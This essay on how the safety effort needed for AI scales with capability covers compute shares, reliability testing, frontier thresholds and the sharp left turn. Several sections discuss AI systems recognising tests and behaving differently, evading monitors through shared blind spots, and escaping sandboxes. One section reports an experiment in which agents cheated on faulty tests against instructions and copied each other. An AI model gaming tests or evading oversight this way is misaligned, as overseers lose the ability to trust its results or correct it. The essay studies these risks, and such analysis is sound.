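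*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of a developer's entire compute: 64% for capability research, 4% for other research, 4% for safeguard classifiers, 19% for customers and 7% idle. Larsen and Dean's blog post of the same name (2026) shows a reallocation that would cut capability research to 19%, raise other research and classifiers to 11% each, and give customers 51%.

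The table converts the shares into ratios, assuming that all research not labelled as safety is capability research. It leaves classifiers out.

| Share | Share of what | Safety effort per unit of capability effort |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge: 20% | Compute secured by 2023 | Falls as compute grows |
| Bengio and colleagues: at least a third | AI research and development budgets | At least 0.50 |
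| Anthropic's estimate: about 6% | Research compute in one week of 2026 | 0.06 |
| Dean and Larsen's example: 4% | All compute | 0.06 |
| Larsen and Dean's reallocation: 11% | All compute | 0.58 |

The reallocation raises the ratio of safety to capability research about ninefold. Safety research grows by a factor of 2.75 and capability research shrinks by a factor of 3.4, so the cut accounts for slightly more than half of the improvement on a log scale. If the running totals of safety and capability research eventually reached the same ratio, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the log-uniform example would be 69% instead of 45%. Larsen and Dean, who don't use the ratio model, roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think this is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover.

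No government has yet adopted any of these numbers as a rule. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, but Gan points out that the accord does not specify an amount of compute for safety research.

### What can a share show?

S and C are running totals, while a measured share covers a period such as a week or a year. Fast growth narrows the difference because recent spending makes up most of the total. Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. At that rate, three quarters of all spending to date occurred in the past year, so a developer that raised its share from 6% to 33% would have a cumulative share of about 26% a year later.

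A larger problem is that compute may be the wrong thing to measure. Anthropic chose it partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But Anthropic says that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models. A company could therefore devote 6% of its research compute and a much larger share of its researchers to safety.

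The result also depends on what counts as safety work. If Dean and Larsen's example included safeguard classifiers, its ratio would rise from 0.06 to 0.125. Dean and Larsen count any research that helps capabilities as capability research, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capability work than count capability work as harmless, because companies would have a reason to relabel their activities to get around a limit. This approach is sensible for a cap on capability research, but it is too strict for measuring safety effort, because in the ratio model much of the research that helps both lowers risk.

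Outside auditors could make the figures more trustworthy. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they divide compute among AI research, safety research and customers, and that third parties verify the reports. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade it. If that means six percentage points of all compute, the error could be larger than the 4% that goes to safety research in their example. Auditors would then catch a large hidden capability programme, but they couldn't tell whether safety's share had doubled.

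One can infer little about risk from even a perfectly measured share without knowing the form of the requirement. Consider a rule that sets safety effort (S) at 10% of capability effort (C), which is exactly enough when C is 10,000 and S is 1,000. When C reaches 100,000, the rule provides 10,000 units of safety effort. This is exactly enough if the requirement is proportional. If the requirement is a fixed threshold, 1,000 units would still be enough, and the other 9,000 are wasted. If κ = 2, safety requires 100,000 units, ten times what the rule provides. The errors reverse at lower levels of capability. When C is 1,000, the rule provides 100 units, which is too little for the fixed threshold of 1,000 but more than the 10 units required if κ = 2.

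Gan offers some support for committing to a constant share despite such uncertainty. The study varies how productive safety research is, how well its results transfer to stronger models and whether danger continues after development ends. If safety work doesn't also advance capability, a split of compute fixed in advance comes within 0.28 percentage points of the catastrophe probability that a fully informed regulator could achieve. If it might, the worst gap in the main case is 5.9 points, and finding out beforehand whether it does would remove that gap. However, the informed regulator must also choose a constant share, so the comparison doesn't test whether a share that rises with capability would do better.

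## Could the requirement grow faster than capability?

The safety requirement grows faster than capability only if κ is above 1. The safety tax then rises with capability, so a developer that is safe when it devotes 10% of its effort to safety will later be unsafe at the same 10%. Many people in AI safety expect the problem to get harder as systems get stronger, but this is a weaker claim. It also holds when κ is between 0 and 1, where safety takes a shrinking share of the total. Most arguments for growing difficulty need an extra assumption to show that κ is above 1, and people usually disagree about that assumption.

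### Reliability

Suppose AI systems take n actions where a single failure could cause a catastrophe, and people want to keep the total risk to 1%. If each action fails independently with probability p, the total risk is about n × p, so p can be at most 0.01/n. For a million such actions, p can be at most 1 in 100 million.

Showing this by testing alone takes a great many tests. A system with failure rate p gets through m trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^m, or about e^(−pm). A flawless run rules out that failure rate with 95% confidence if this probability is at most 5%, which makes pm about 3. Putting in p = 0.01/n gives

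m ≈ 300 × n

A million consequential actions therefore require 300 million failure-free trials. The number of trials is proportional to n, so the tax rises only if n grows faster than C or if each trial takes more effort. For example, if n grows as C^1.2 and the effort per trial as C^0.3, κ is 1.5.

n will not necessarily outgrow C. It could grow quickly because running a given model gets cheaper over time, so a dollar buys more actions, and because people trust better systems with more important work. But n includes only the actions that could end in catastrophe, and developers have some control over how many of those there are. Gooen calculates that if developers can confine the danger to 0.1% of actions, making those actions a hundred times more expensive adds only about 10% to the total cost. This approach fails if the risk is spread thinly over all tasks, which Gooen considers unlikely.

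Developers can also add layers, such as a monitor that checks every action. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if the system and the monitor both fail. If their failures are independent, each can have a failure rate as high as √(0.01/n), and testing each takes about 30 × √n trials. For a million actions, each layer needs 30,000 trials instead of 300 million. If n grows in proportion to C, κ falls to 0.5.

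The whole saving depends on the system and the monitor failing independently. If they share a blind spot, perhaps because they learned from the same data, they will fail together, and testing them separately won't reveal it. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) include combining correlated evidence among the tasks at which human judgement is systematically flawed, and worry that safety assessments could be badly wrong even when every piece of evidence in them is right.

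*The Alignment Trap* (2025) adds the premise that society will rationally demand ever smaller probabilities of catastrophe as more capable systems become able to do more damage, which would make the requirement steeper. If the tolerated risk falls from 1% to 0.1% while n rises tenfold, the number of trials rises a hundredfold, as if κ were 2. But R(C) is the effort that keeps risk at one chosen level. Demanding a lower risk means moving to a stricter contour, which would take more effort even if capability stayed the same. The premise affects κ only if people hold expected damage constant instead of probability, and then only until systems can do the worst damage possible.

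*The Alignment Trap* also presents a proof that verifying the alignment of highly expressive systems is computationally intractable. Results of this kind usually concern the worst case, where one method has to work on every possible system. A developer only has to verify the system it builds, and can try to build one that is easier to verify.

### Failures between agents

A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 agents, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000. If the number of agents grows in proportion to capability effort, κ approaches 2 when safety requires checking every pair and 3 when it requires checking every group of three.

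This matters only if some failures arise between agents and don't show up when people test the agents one at a time. Anderson (2026) argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that they do, because a group need not have the safety properties of its members. The best experimental evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which covers 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

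When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could open a shared record of their teammates' work, 94% of those who saw a cheat that the automatic check had accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats in one experiment, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Contagion from the planted cheater doesn't explain all of this, because 11% of the 191 agents Vaid had not planted in each network is about 21, and the planted cheater had only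 six neighbours. In a follow-up experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test raised cheating from 0% to 14%, which suggests another cause.

So some failures do depend on what other agents are doing, but the effort needed to prevent them may not grow with the square of n. A network of 256 agents has 32,640 pairs, but only 768 links if each agent has six neighbours. If the number of neighbours per agent stays fixed as the network grows, the number of links grows in proportion to n. Even if every agent reads every other agent's work, checking each submission once before it enters the record would take only n checks. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before labelling work as accepted, though nobody has yet tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. Team size alone had little effect when the record was empty, with 2 of 159 agents cheating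 in teams of 256 and 0 of 155 in teams of seven.

Contagion could still raise κ by another route. Suppose each agent starts a failure with a small probability p, and each failure spreads to a fixed fraction of the network. The expected number of failing agents then grows as p × n², because a larger network has more places for a failure to start and more agents for it to reach. To hold that number steady, p must fall as 1/n², and the number of trials needed to demonstrate such a low p grows with n². Vaid's networks were all the same size, so we can't tell from them whether a cheat reaches a fixed fraction of agents or a fixed number. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only one kind of task. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, and never cheated.

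Even a small quadratic term would eventually matter. Suppose that checking individual agents takes 0.1 × C units of effort and checking their interactions takes 0.0001 × C². At C = 100 the tax is 11% and κ is 1.09, which looks proportional. At C = 1,000 the tax is 20% and κ is 1.5. At C = 10,000 the tax is 110% and κ is 1.91. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* proves that, in general, when the total is a sum of power laws, the largest exponent among the risks that developers correct determines the long-run outcome, and a curve fitted to small models underestimates it. The framework's first measurements on open models gave exponents below 1 wherever they were conclusive, which is reassuring only if no faster-growing risk is hidden in the total.

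### When people can no longer judge the work

People may also lose the ability to tell good work from bad. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people can't check the plans of a system smarter than they are, because it searches through options they would never consider and its actions take effect in a world they only partly understand. If people could work out every effect of a plan beforehand, the system that made it would be weaker than they are in that domain.

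Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a related argument about alignment research. Because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, researchers have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests and probes of a model's internal workings, and then judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", one that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Anthropic ran into a mild form of the problem when it built a test of how well models judge proposals for safety research. Experienced researchers often disagreed about the proposals, so Anthropic focused on those they agreed on.

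Bowkis and colleagues expect such tasks to get harder because more capable agents will produce more complex work and could be misaligned in more ways. If so, people will have more things to check and each check will take longer, so κ will be the sum of the exponents for the number of checks and the time per check. For example, if a tenfold rise in capability brought ten times as many results to review, and each took twice as long, the work would rise twentyfold and κ would be about 1.3. Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate either rate.

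In the extreme case that Yudkowsky has in mind, people can't judge a system's work at all above some level of capability. No amount of human review is enough beyond that level, so the curve turns vertical there and no exponent describes it. Developers would need a method that doesn't rely on people judging the finished work. One candidate is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that good performance carries over to the rest. Another is scalable oversight, which includes breaking a hard judgement into parts that people can manage. Bowkis and colleagues think both have serious gaps. In experiments where the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees, oversight has so far succeeded less often as the difference in capability grows.

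A capable system may also work against its safeguards. Yudkowsky points out that such a system can choose what to show people, including how capable it appears. The figure of 300 × n trials assumes that a system behaves the same way in trials as in use. If it can recognise a trial, a flawless run of any length is no longer good evidence of safety. Training the system against a detector of bad intentions doesn't solve this, because it partly rewards bad intentions that are harder to detect.

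How much effort this takes depends on how quickly safeguards have to improve. The requirement may be proportional in levels, meaning that the strength of safeguards must stay in a constant ratio to the capability of the system they contain. In that case, κ exceeds 1 only if safety research has steeper diminishing returns than capability research. There is some reason to think it does, since capability researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark and try again, whereas alignment researchers can't directly observe what they want to improve. But steeper diminishing returns are a property of the research, and the deceptiveness of AI systems doesn't establish them.

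Yudkowsky's pessimism doesn't depend on a rising tax. The MIRI essay describes a hypothetical textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that work in practice. With its help, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. On this view the solution takes little effort to apply, much as in a once-and-done problem, but people have to discover it before a deadline and can't learn from a fatal mistake. In the notation used here, that is a very large D with a time limit, which is compatible with κ = 0. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's fears can therefore accept the reply that safety knowledge is reusable, but would answer that nobody has that knowledge yet.

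### Less time for the same work

The time limit also affects the requirement. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too, so waiting isn't safe unless everyone waits. If AI speeds up research in general, the time between one level of capability and the next will also shrink.

Hiring more researchers speeds up only work that can be divided among them, and even then, finishing sooner takes more researcher-years in total. Suppose that quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles their speed, and that 100 of them would solve a problem in ten years, a total of 1,000 researcher-years. Finishing in five years would take 400 people and 2,000 researcher-years, and finishing in one year would take 10,000 people and 10,000 researcher-years. If each tenfold rise in capability took half as long as the one before,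 the researcher-years needed for a given piece of safety work would double each time, and a requirement that would otherwise be proportional to capability would have κ = 1.3.

Capability researchers face the same constraint, though. As Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains, two teams that do the same research achieve little more than one. Extra people and computers speed up progress only to the extent that researchers can split the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. A rushed developer therefore wastes effort on capability as well as on safety. Since C counts effort, haste raises the tax only if safety research is harder to divide than capability research. It may be harder to divide if it depends on a series of new concepts, each of which makes the next possible. But safety work is easy to divide when it involves running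 many tests on existing models.

AI labour could relieve the shortages of both time and judgement. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the AI agents that outdid experienced researchers took an average of 6.4 hours and cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage because it uses the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and it covers only failures that benchmarks can measure. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith is similarly most optimistic about research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods. Carlsmith hopes that a great deal of such research would help people automate conceptual alignment research safely. Doing so would require ways to evaluate work that neither experiments nor proofs can check, and either AI systems that aren't scheming or a way to get good work out of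 those that are.

But AI labour also does capability research. If a hundredfold increase in the supply of researchers speeds up safety and capability work equally, the tax doesn't change.

### A tax that rises and then falls

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, argues that the required safety tax rises if developers automate capability research faster than safety research, and falls if they do the reverse. Suppose safety takes one unit of effective work for every ten units of effective capability work. If AI makes a dollar of capability research ten times as productive and a dollar of safety research only three times as productive, required safety spending rises from 10% to 33% of capability spending. With the two multipliers swapped, it falls to 3%.

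Cotton-Barratt's first reason for placing the peak at mild to moderate superintelligence is that earlier systems could do little harm. Systems about as good as people at research and strategy have few ways to threaten humanity's survival. They would find it hard to build their own power base, or to secretly assemble enough computing power to run a leading AI lab. They might try to steer an existing lab from inside, but its staff would be watching for that.

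The middle period is more dangerous partly because the systems are stronger and partly because automation is likely to be most uneven then. Before then, people automate research at human speed, so no field can get far ahead of the others. Strong superintelligence could probably automate every field, and the balance would depend on how people divided the compute. In between, AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research but not others. Cotton-Barratt concedes that the unevenness might favour safety. But good metrics are easier to design for capability research, and safety research may require philosophical judgement that AI acquires later.

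By the time strong superintelligence arrives, moderately superintelligent systems should have worked out much of the general theory of aligning stronger ones. People should also understand the dangers better, which would make it easier to coordinate on a large safety effort if one were still necessary. A new kind of AI could make some of this knowledge obsolete, but probably not all of it.

Will Aldred objected in the comments that strong superintelligence might not be philosophically competent. Aldred put the chance that it would be, by default, at 30 or 40%, even if the system was trying to do what its developers intended. Cotton-Barratt replied that the argument requires only a weak form of competence, the ability to reason well about empirical questions that nobody can yet test, such as whether a planned system would do something terrible. Developers could select for this ability in toy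 settings where they already know the answers. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on success in toy settings carrying over to the real question, and Bowkis and colleagues identify this as one of the gaps.

Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in this picture and gives no numbers for it. The table uses invented numbers to show how a peak would affect κ.

| Capability effort (C) | Safety tax | Required safety effort | κ since the previous row |
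|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | – |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 50,000 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 0.3 |

The requirement grows faster than capability up to C = 10,000 and more slowly after that, although the total never stops rising. Someone who fitted a power law to the first three rows would predict a requirement of 100 million at C = 1,000,000, which is a thousand times too high. With a hidden quadratic term, early measurements would instead make the later requirement look too small. Evidence that κ is above or below 1 today is therefore weak evidence about its value after capability has grown by several factors of ten. The eventual fall in the tax also doesn't help a developer who can't meet the peak, since in this example the tax reaches 100% at C = 10,000 before it falls to 10% at C = 1,000,000.

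## What if new capability levels demand new safety methods?

On the curves so far, a slightly more capable system needs at most slightly more safety work. A step requirement is different. It stays flat over a range of capability and then jumps, because systems have gained an ability that existing safety methods can't handle. If the jumps come at capability levels C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, and their sizes are J₁, J₂, J₃ and so on, then

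R(C) = the sum of Jᵢ over every i for which Cᵢ ≤ C

A fixed threshold that starts when systems become dangerous is a staircase with one step. The staircase in the table has three steps, with jumps of 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

| Capability effort (C) | Required safety effort | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|
| Just below 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Just below 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 11% |
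| Just below 100,000 | 1,100 | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | 11,100 | 11.1% |

Researchers who measured the requirement at C = 2,000 and again at C = 9,000 would estimate κ to be 0 and might think the problem was solved. If they compared only the points just after each jump, they would estimate it to be about 1.

The formula also adds up safety effort as if any work could count towards any jump. Suppose the field has done 1,100 units of work when C reaches 10,000. The total matches the requirement, but if all of it went into methods for the first level and those methods are useless at the second, the field still has 1,000 units to do. If a fifth of the surplus work carries over, it has 800 to do. So under a step requirement it matters which problems the work addressed, and research on the next level's problems can be especially valuable shortly before the jump.

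Time is the other difficulty. Suppose the field does 200 units of safety work a year and capability effort doubles every six months. If researchers can't start on the second jump until C reaches it, the 1,000 units of work it requires will take five years, but C will pass the third jump after 20 months. To be ready on time, they would have to start five years early, when C was about 10. If, as before, four times the staff work only twice as fast, finishing in one year takes 5,000 units of effort instead of 1,000.

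### Steps that companies have written down

A developer can prepare for a jump it knows about. In February 2026, Anthropic expected that it might one day have to stop attackers more sophisticated than any it could simulate with its existing tests, which included paying outsiders to find ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes its goal of developing an internal method at least as good at finding such weaknesses as all those outsiders combined. Anthropic met the goal in October, about three months early.

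The main AI companies have built such expectations into their safety policies. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required, called AI Safety Levels or ASLs. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The version in force in late 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still uses ASLs to describe current safeguards, but has no fixed lists for future levels. It names four thresholds:

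- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- standing in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- having enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- automating the work of top research teams in key fields

Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument at each threshold that the danger is under control. It says it can't commit on its own to following all its industry-wide recommendations.

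Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI has already crossed one of these thresholds. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified them. OpenAI therefore knew roughly at what capability level the required safety effort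 would jump, but not by how much.

On August 7, 2026, after a few days of test results, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and a follow-up list what it added:

- isolated testing environments, and sealed-off "sandboxes" for running code
- restrictions on access to networks and tools
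- stronger protection and encryption for the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned
- automated monitoring whenever Astra used tools, where the existing rule covered only evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward)
- a pause on internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new standards
- tests by government agencies and AI safety organisations

The follow-up, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), reports some of the delays and computation involved. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Monitoring took roughly 20% as much computation as the work it covered. OpenAI was also responding to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, so not all of this was due to the threshold. On September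 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical and described stronger safeguards for its release.

The monitoring cost doesn't fit a pure staircase, which would be flat between steps. OpenAI has to pay for monitoring as long as people use the model, and the cost grows with use. Crossing the threshold therefore raised the requirement at once and also made it grow faster afterwards.

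To gain time, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Whether weeks are enough depends on the size of the jump. At 200 units a year, six weeks allows 23 units of work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which in these terms implies a very large jump.

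### Real steps or convenient triggers?

A threshold gives a company's staff a rule for deciding whether to release a model, which would be useful even if the danger rose smoothly. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives an administrative reason for cutting the company's capability levels to two, because they "map to specific operational commitments".

Anthropic's records give further reason to doubt that the steps are natural. In 2025 it stopped promising to define tests for each level before reaching the one below, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It had already withdrawn one step in 2024, when it concluded that the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously, at the level its first policy had treated as a trigger for stronger safeguards, didn't call for them. For the second of its four thresholds, new biological and chemical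 weapons, Anthropic recommends measures similar to those for the first but to a higher standard, which sounds more like a gradual increase than a step.

It can also be hard to tell when a model has reached a capability threshold. In its February 2026 account of its policy updates, Anthropic said it was "increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that its models had reached an earlier threshold for automating AI research. Ruling this out took more subjective judgement than the company liked.

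But some of the steps do reflect a change in the problem. The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it isn't capable enough to do serious harm. OpenAI relied on this argument until 2025, when it wrote that its models' limitations had so far made them safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. Anthropic likewise expects that the argument that models won't commit sabotage may at first rest mostly on what they can't do. Once models are too capable for this argument, a developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as proof that its monitoring works or that the model doesn't tend to deceive people. Years of tests showing that earlier models were too weak to be dangerous provide little of this evidence.

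The safety effort required can also jump suddenly even when capability rises smoothly. A sandbox with one obscure flaw contains every model that can't find the flaw and fails against the first that can. The companies probably chose their exact thresholds for convenience, but a safeguard with a breaking point does create a real jump in required effort at some level of capability.

### The sharp left turn

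Perhaps nobody knows where that breaking point is. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) predicts a "sharp left turn", when AI systems start to work very well in domains far beyond their training and become able to reshape the world in ways that humans can and chimpanzees can't. He expects their alignment to fail at this point because it won't generalise along with their capabilities.

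The argument relies on a comparison with evolution, which selected human ancestors for leaving descendants. General intelligence then let people do things no ancestor had done, such as fly to the Moon, but it also let them invent contraception. Their abilities carried over to the new circumstances, but the aim evolution had selected for did not. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* gives a reason to expect the same of AI. False beliefs lead to failed predictions, which tend to correct the beliefs, but nothing in the world corrects a goal that only happened to earn high scores in training.

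In a follow-up, Soares adds that the turn would probably break many of a system's existing alignment properties. This would be worse than an ordinary jump, because developers would have to do new work and would also lose the benefit of their earlier work.

Yudkowsky also argues that alignment has to succeed on the first critical try, meaning the first time people run a system that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. This argument applies whether the required safety effort rises smoothly or in a step. On a smooth curve, though, systems just below the dangerous level would fail in similar ways with smaller consequences, and developers could learn from those failures. If a step separates those systems from the dangerous one, developers may learn nothing about the fatal failure from the earlier ones.

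The prediction combines several claims that one can accept or reject separately. *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model* (Krakovna et al., 2022) distinguishes three of them, which are that capabilities will generalise to many domains, that existing alignment techniques will then fail, and that people won't be able to intervene. Someone could accept the first and still think that the techniques will hold, or that people will notice in time to intervene.

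How much safety work fails at a new capability level also depends on what that work must achieve. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a response to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith aims for enough control over AI systems' motivations and options to use their labour safely. This level of control may be easier to preserve through a jump in capability than a complete match with human values.

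Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities because it is usually easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about. A system could therefore understand what people want before it can do much damage. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic, but he thinks the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different systems. People can keep correcting a system they supervise closely, whereas the goals of one that learns and acts mostly on its own may drift where nobody is checking.

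A commenter replied that capabilities will probably grow smoothly, so developers can learn from each generation of models and add whatever was missing to the next one's training. The commenter conceded that this argument might not hold if AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. Byrnes summarized the reply as the claim that no sharp left turn will ever happen because none has happened yet, and admitted that his summary was uncharitable.

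Two simple models illustrate the disagreement. In the first, every generation has the same unknown chance of breaking the existing safety methods. Someone who starts with no idea what that chance is can use Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance that the next generation fails at 1/(n + 2) after n successes. After eight successes it is 10%, and it keeps falling with each further success.

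Suppose instead that there is definitely one breaking point between C = 10,000 and C = 1,000,000, and that every doubling in that range is equally likely to contain it. At C = 10,000, the chance of hitting it in the next doubling is 15%. Each doubling that passes safely raises the chance for the next one, because less of the range is left. If nothing has gone wrong by C = 100,000, the chance is 30%.

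A good record therefore reassures only people who doubt that a breaking point exists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in newer ones. It also lists possible sudden changes in capabilities and propensities with scale among the limitations of its assessment.

### Scales of difficulty

Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) resembles another staircase, with levels that rank how hard alignment could turn out to be. At level 1, AI systems are aligned by default, and at level 2, training on human feedback is enough. Higher levels require progressively more powerful methods, including some not yet invented, and at level 10 alignment is impossible. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) has a coarser version with optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios.

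These levels describe different worlds that people might turn out to live in, not stages that AI systems pass through as they improve. Human feedback will still be enough for very advanced systems if the world is at level 2, but will eventually fail if it is at level 8, however well it works today. An ASL, by contrast, describes the safeguards for models of a certain capability, so a company will move through several ASLs in any world where AI keeps improving.

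In the notation used here, Martin's scale mostly ranks possible values of D, along with the kind of work involved, while company thresholds are points along C. Human feedback works on current models, but it would also work on the lowest step of a much harder world, so its success doesn't show that the world is at level 2.

### Do methods carry over?

The clearest small example of a step is in Kutasov and colleagues' *Teaching Claude Why*, where conversation-based safety training stopped being adequate once models acted on their own. The jump in effort was not very large. Training on advice about ethical dilemmas helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AI systems. But the researchers found these remedies after the old training had fallen short, in a setting where failure did little harm.

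Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team is more pessimistic about alignment training in general, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that it "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, since some kinds of training can generalise well even if developers can't yet count on picking one.

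Neither source measures transfer from one generation of models to the next. Both mainly concern whether an already trained model behaves well in new situations. Developers train each generation afresh, so a method with narrow effects could still work on every new model if they repeated it and covered the right situations each time. Conversely, a method that generalised widely in Claude Sonnet 4 might not do so in a model that is better at recognising tests. Chen and colleagues' methods did carry over to larger models, but only somewhat larger ones.

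Poor generalisation across situations is still a warning about steps, because more capable models can get into situations that their predecessors couldn't. Developers can include those situations in training only if they think of them beforehand. A more direct test would be to choose a safety method using today's models, apply it unchanged to the next few generations, and check each generation on tasks that the previous one couldn't do. A gradual decline in how well the method worked would suggest a smooth curve, and a sudden failure after several successes would suggest a step.

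## How much does the assumed form change the value of one more unit of research?

A funder deciding on a grant needs to know how much one more unit of safety effort would reduce the probability of catastrophe. Two people can assume different functional forms for how the required effort depends on AI capability, and so disagree completely about the odds of success, but still agree on that reduction.

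One formula covers all the smooth forms. Safety effort is sufficient if S exceeds D × C^κ. Dividing by C^κ and taking logarithms turns this into the condition that ln D is less than ln(S/C^κ). If F gives the probability that ln D is below any given value, then

Chance of success = F(ln(S/C^κ))

and differentiating with respect to S gives the marginal value,

f(ln(S/C^κ)) / S

Here f is the probability density of ln D, which is high where a lot of probability falls within a small range of ln D. The formula divides by S because one unit is a smaller percentage of a larger total.

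Dividing safety effort S by C^κ converts it into the equivalent effort at C = 1, much as adjusting for inflation converts today's wages into an earlier year's money. When C is 10, 300 units of effort become 300 adjusted units under a fixed threshold, 30 under a proportional requirement and 3 if κ = 2. The form affects the marginal value only through this adjusted effort, which determines the field's position in the distribution of D.

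### When the form makes no difference

If D is log-uniform, f equals 1/w throughout the range, where w is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the highest plausible difficulty to the lowest. The marginal value is then 1/(S × w), which does not depend on κ. The ratio model gave a special case of this result, where the next unit of safety effort was worth the same whether C was 5,000 or 20,000.

With the earlier range of 10 to 100,000, w is 9.2. If C is 10 and S is 3,000, the chance of success is 62% under a fixed threshold, 37% under a proportional requirement and 12% if κ = 2. One more unit of research adds 0.0036 percentage points in all three cases. Someone who believes in the fixed threshold should therefore be much less worried than someone who believes κ = 2, but both should pay the same for an extra researcher.

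This agreement holds only while adjusted effort stays within the range of plausible difficulties. If S is only 300 and κ = 2, adjusted effort is 3, which is below the lowest plausible difficulty, so the next unit of research achieves nothing by itself. If κ is 0 or 1, it adds 0.036 points. With S held at 300, adjusted effort falls below the range once C passes 5.5 if κ = 2 and once C passes 30 if κ = 1, but never does so under a fixed threshold.

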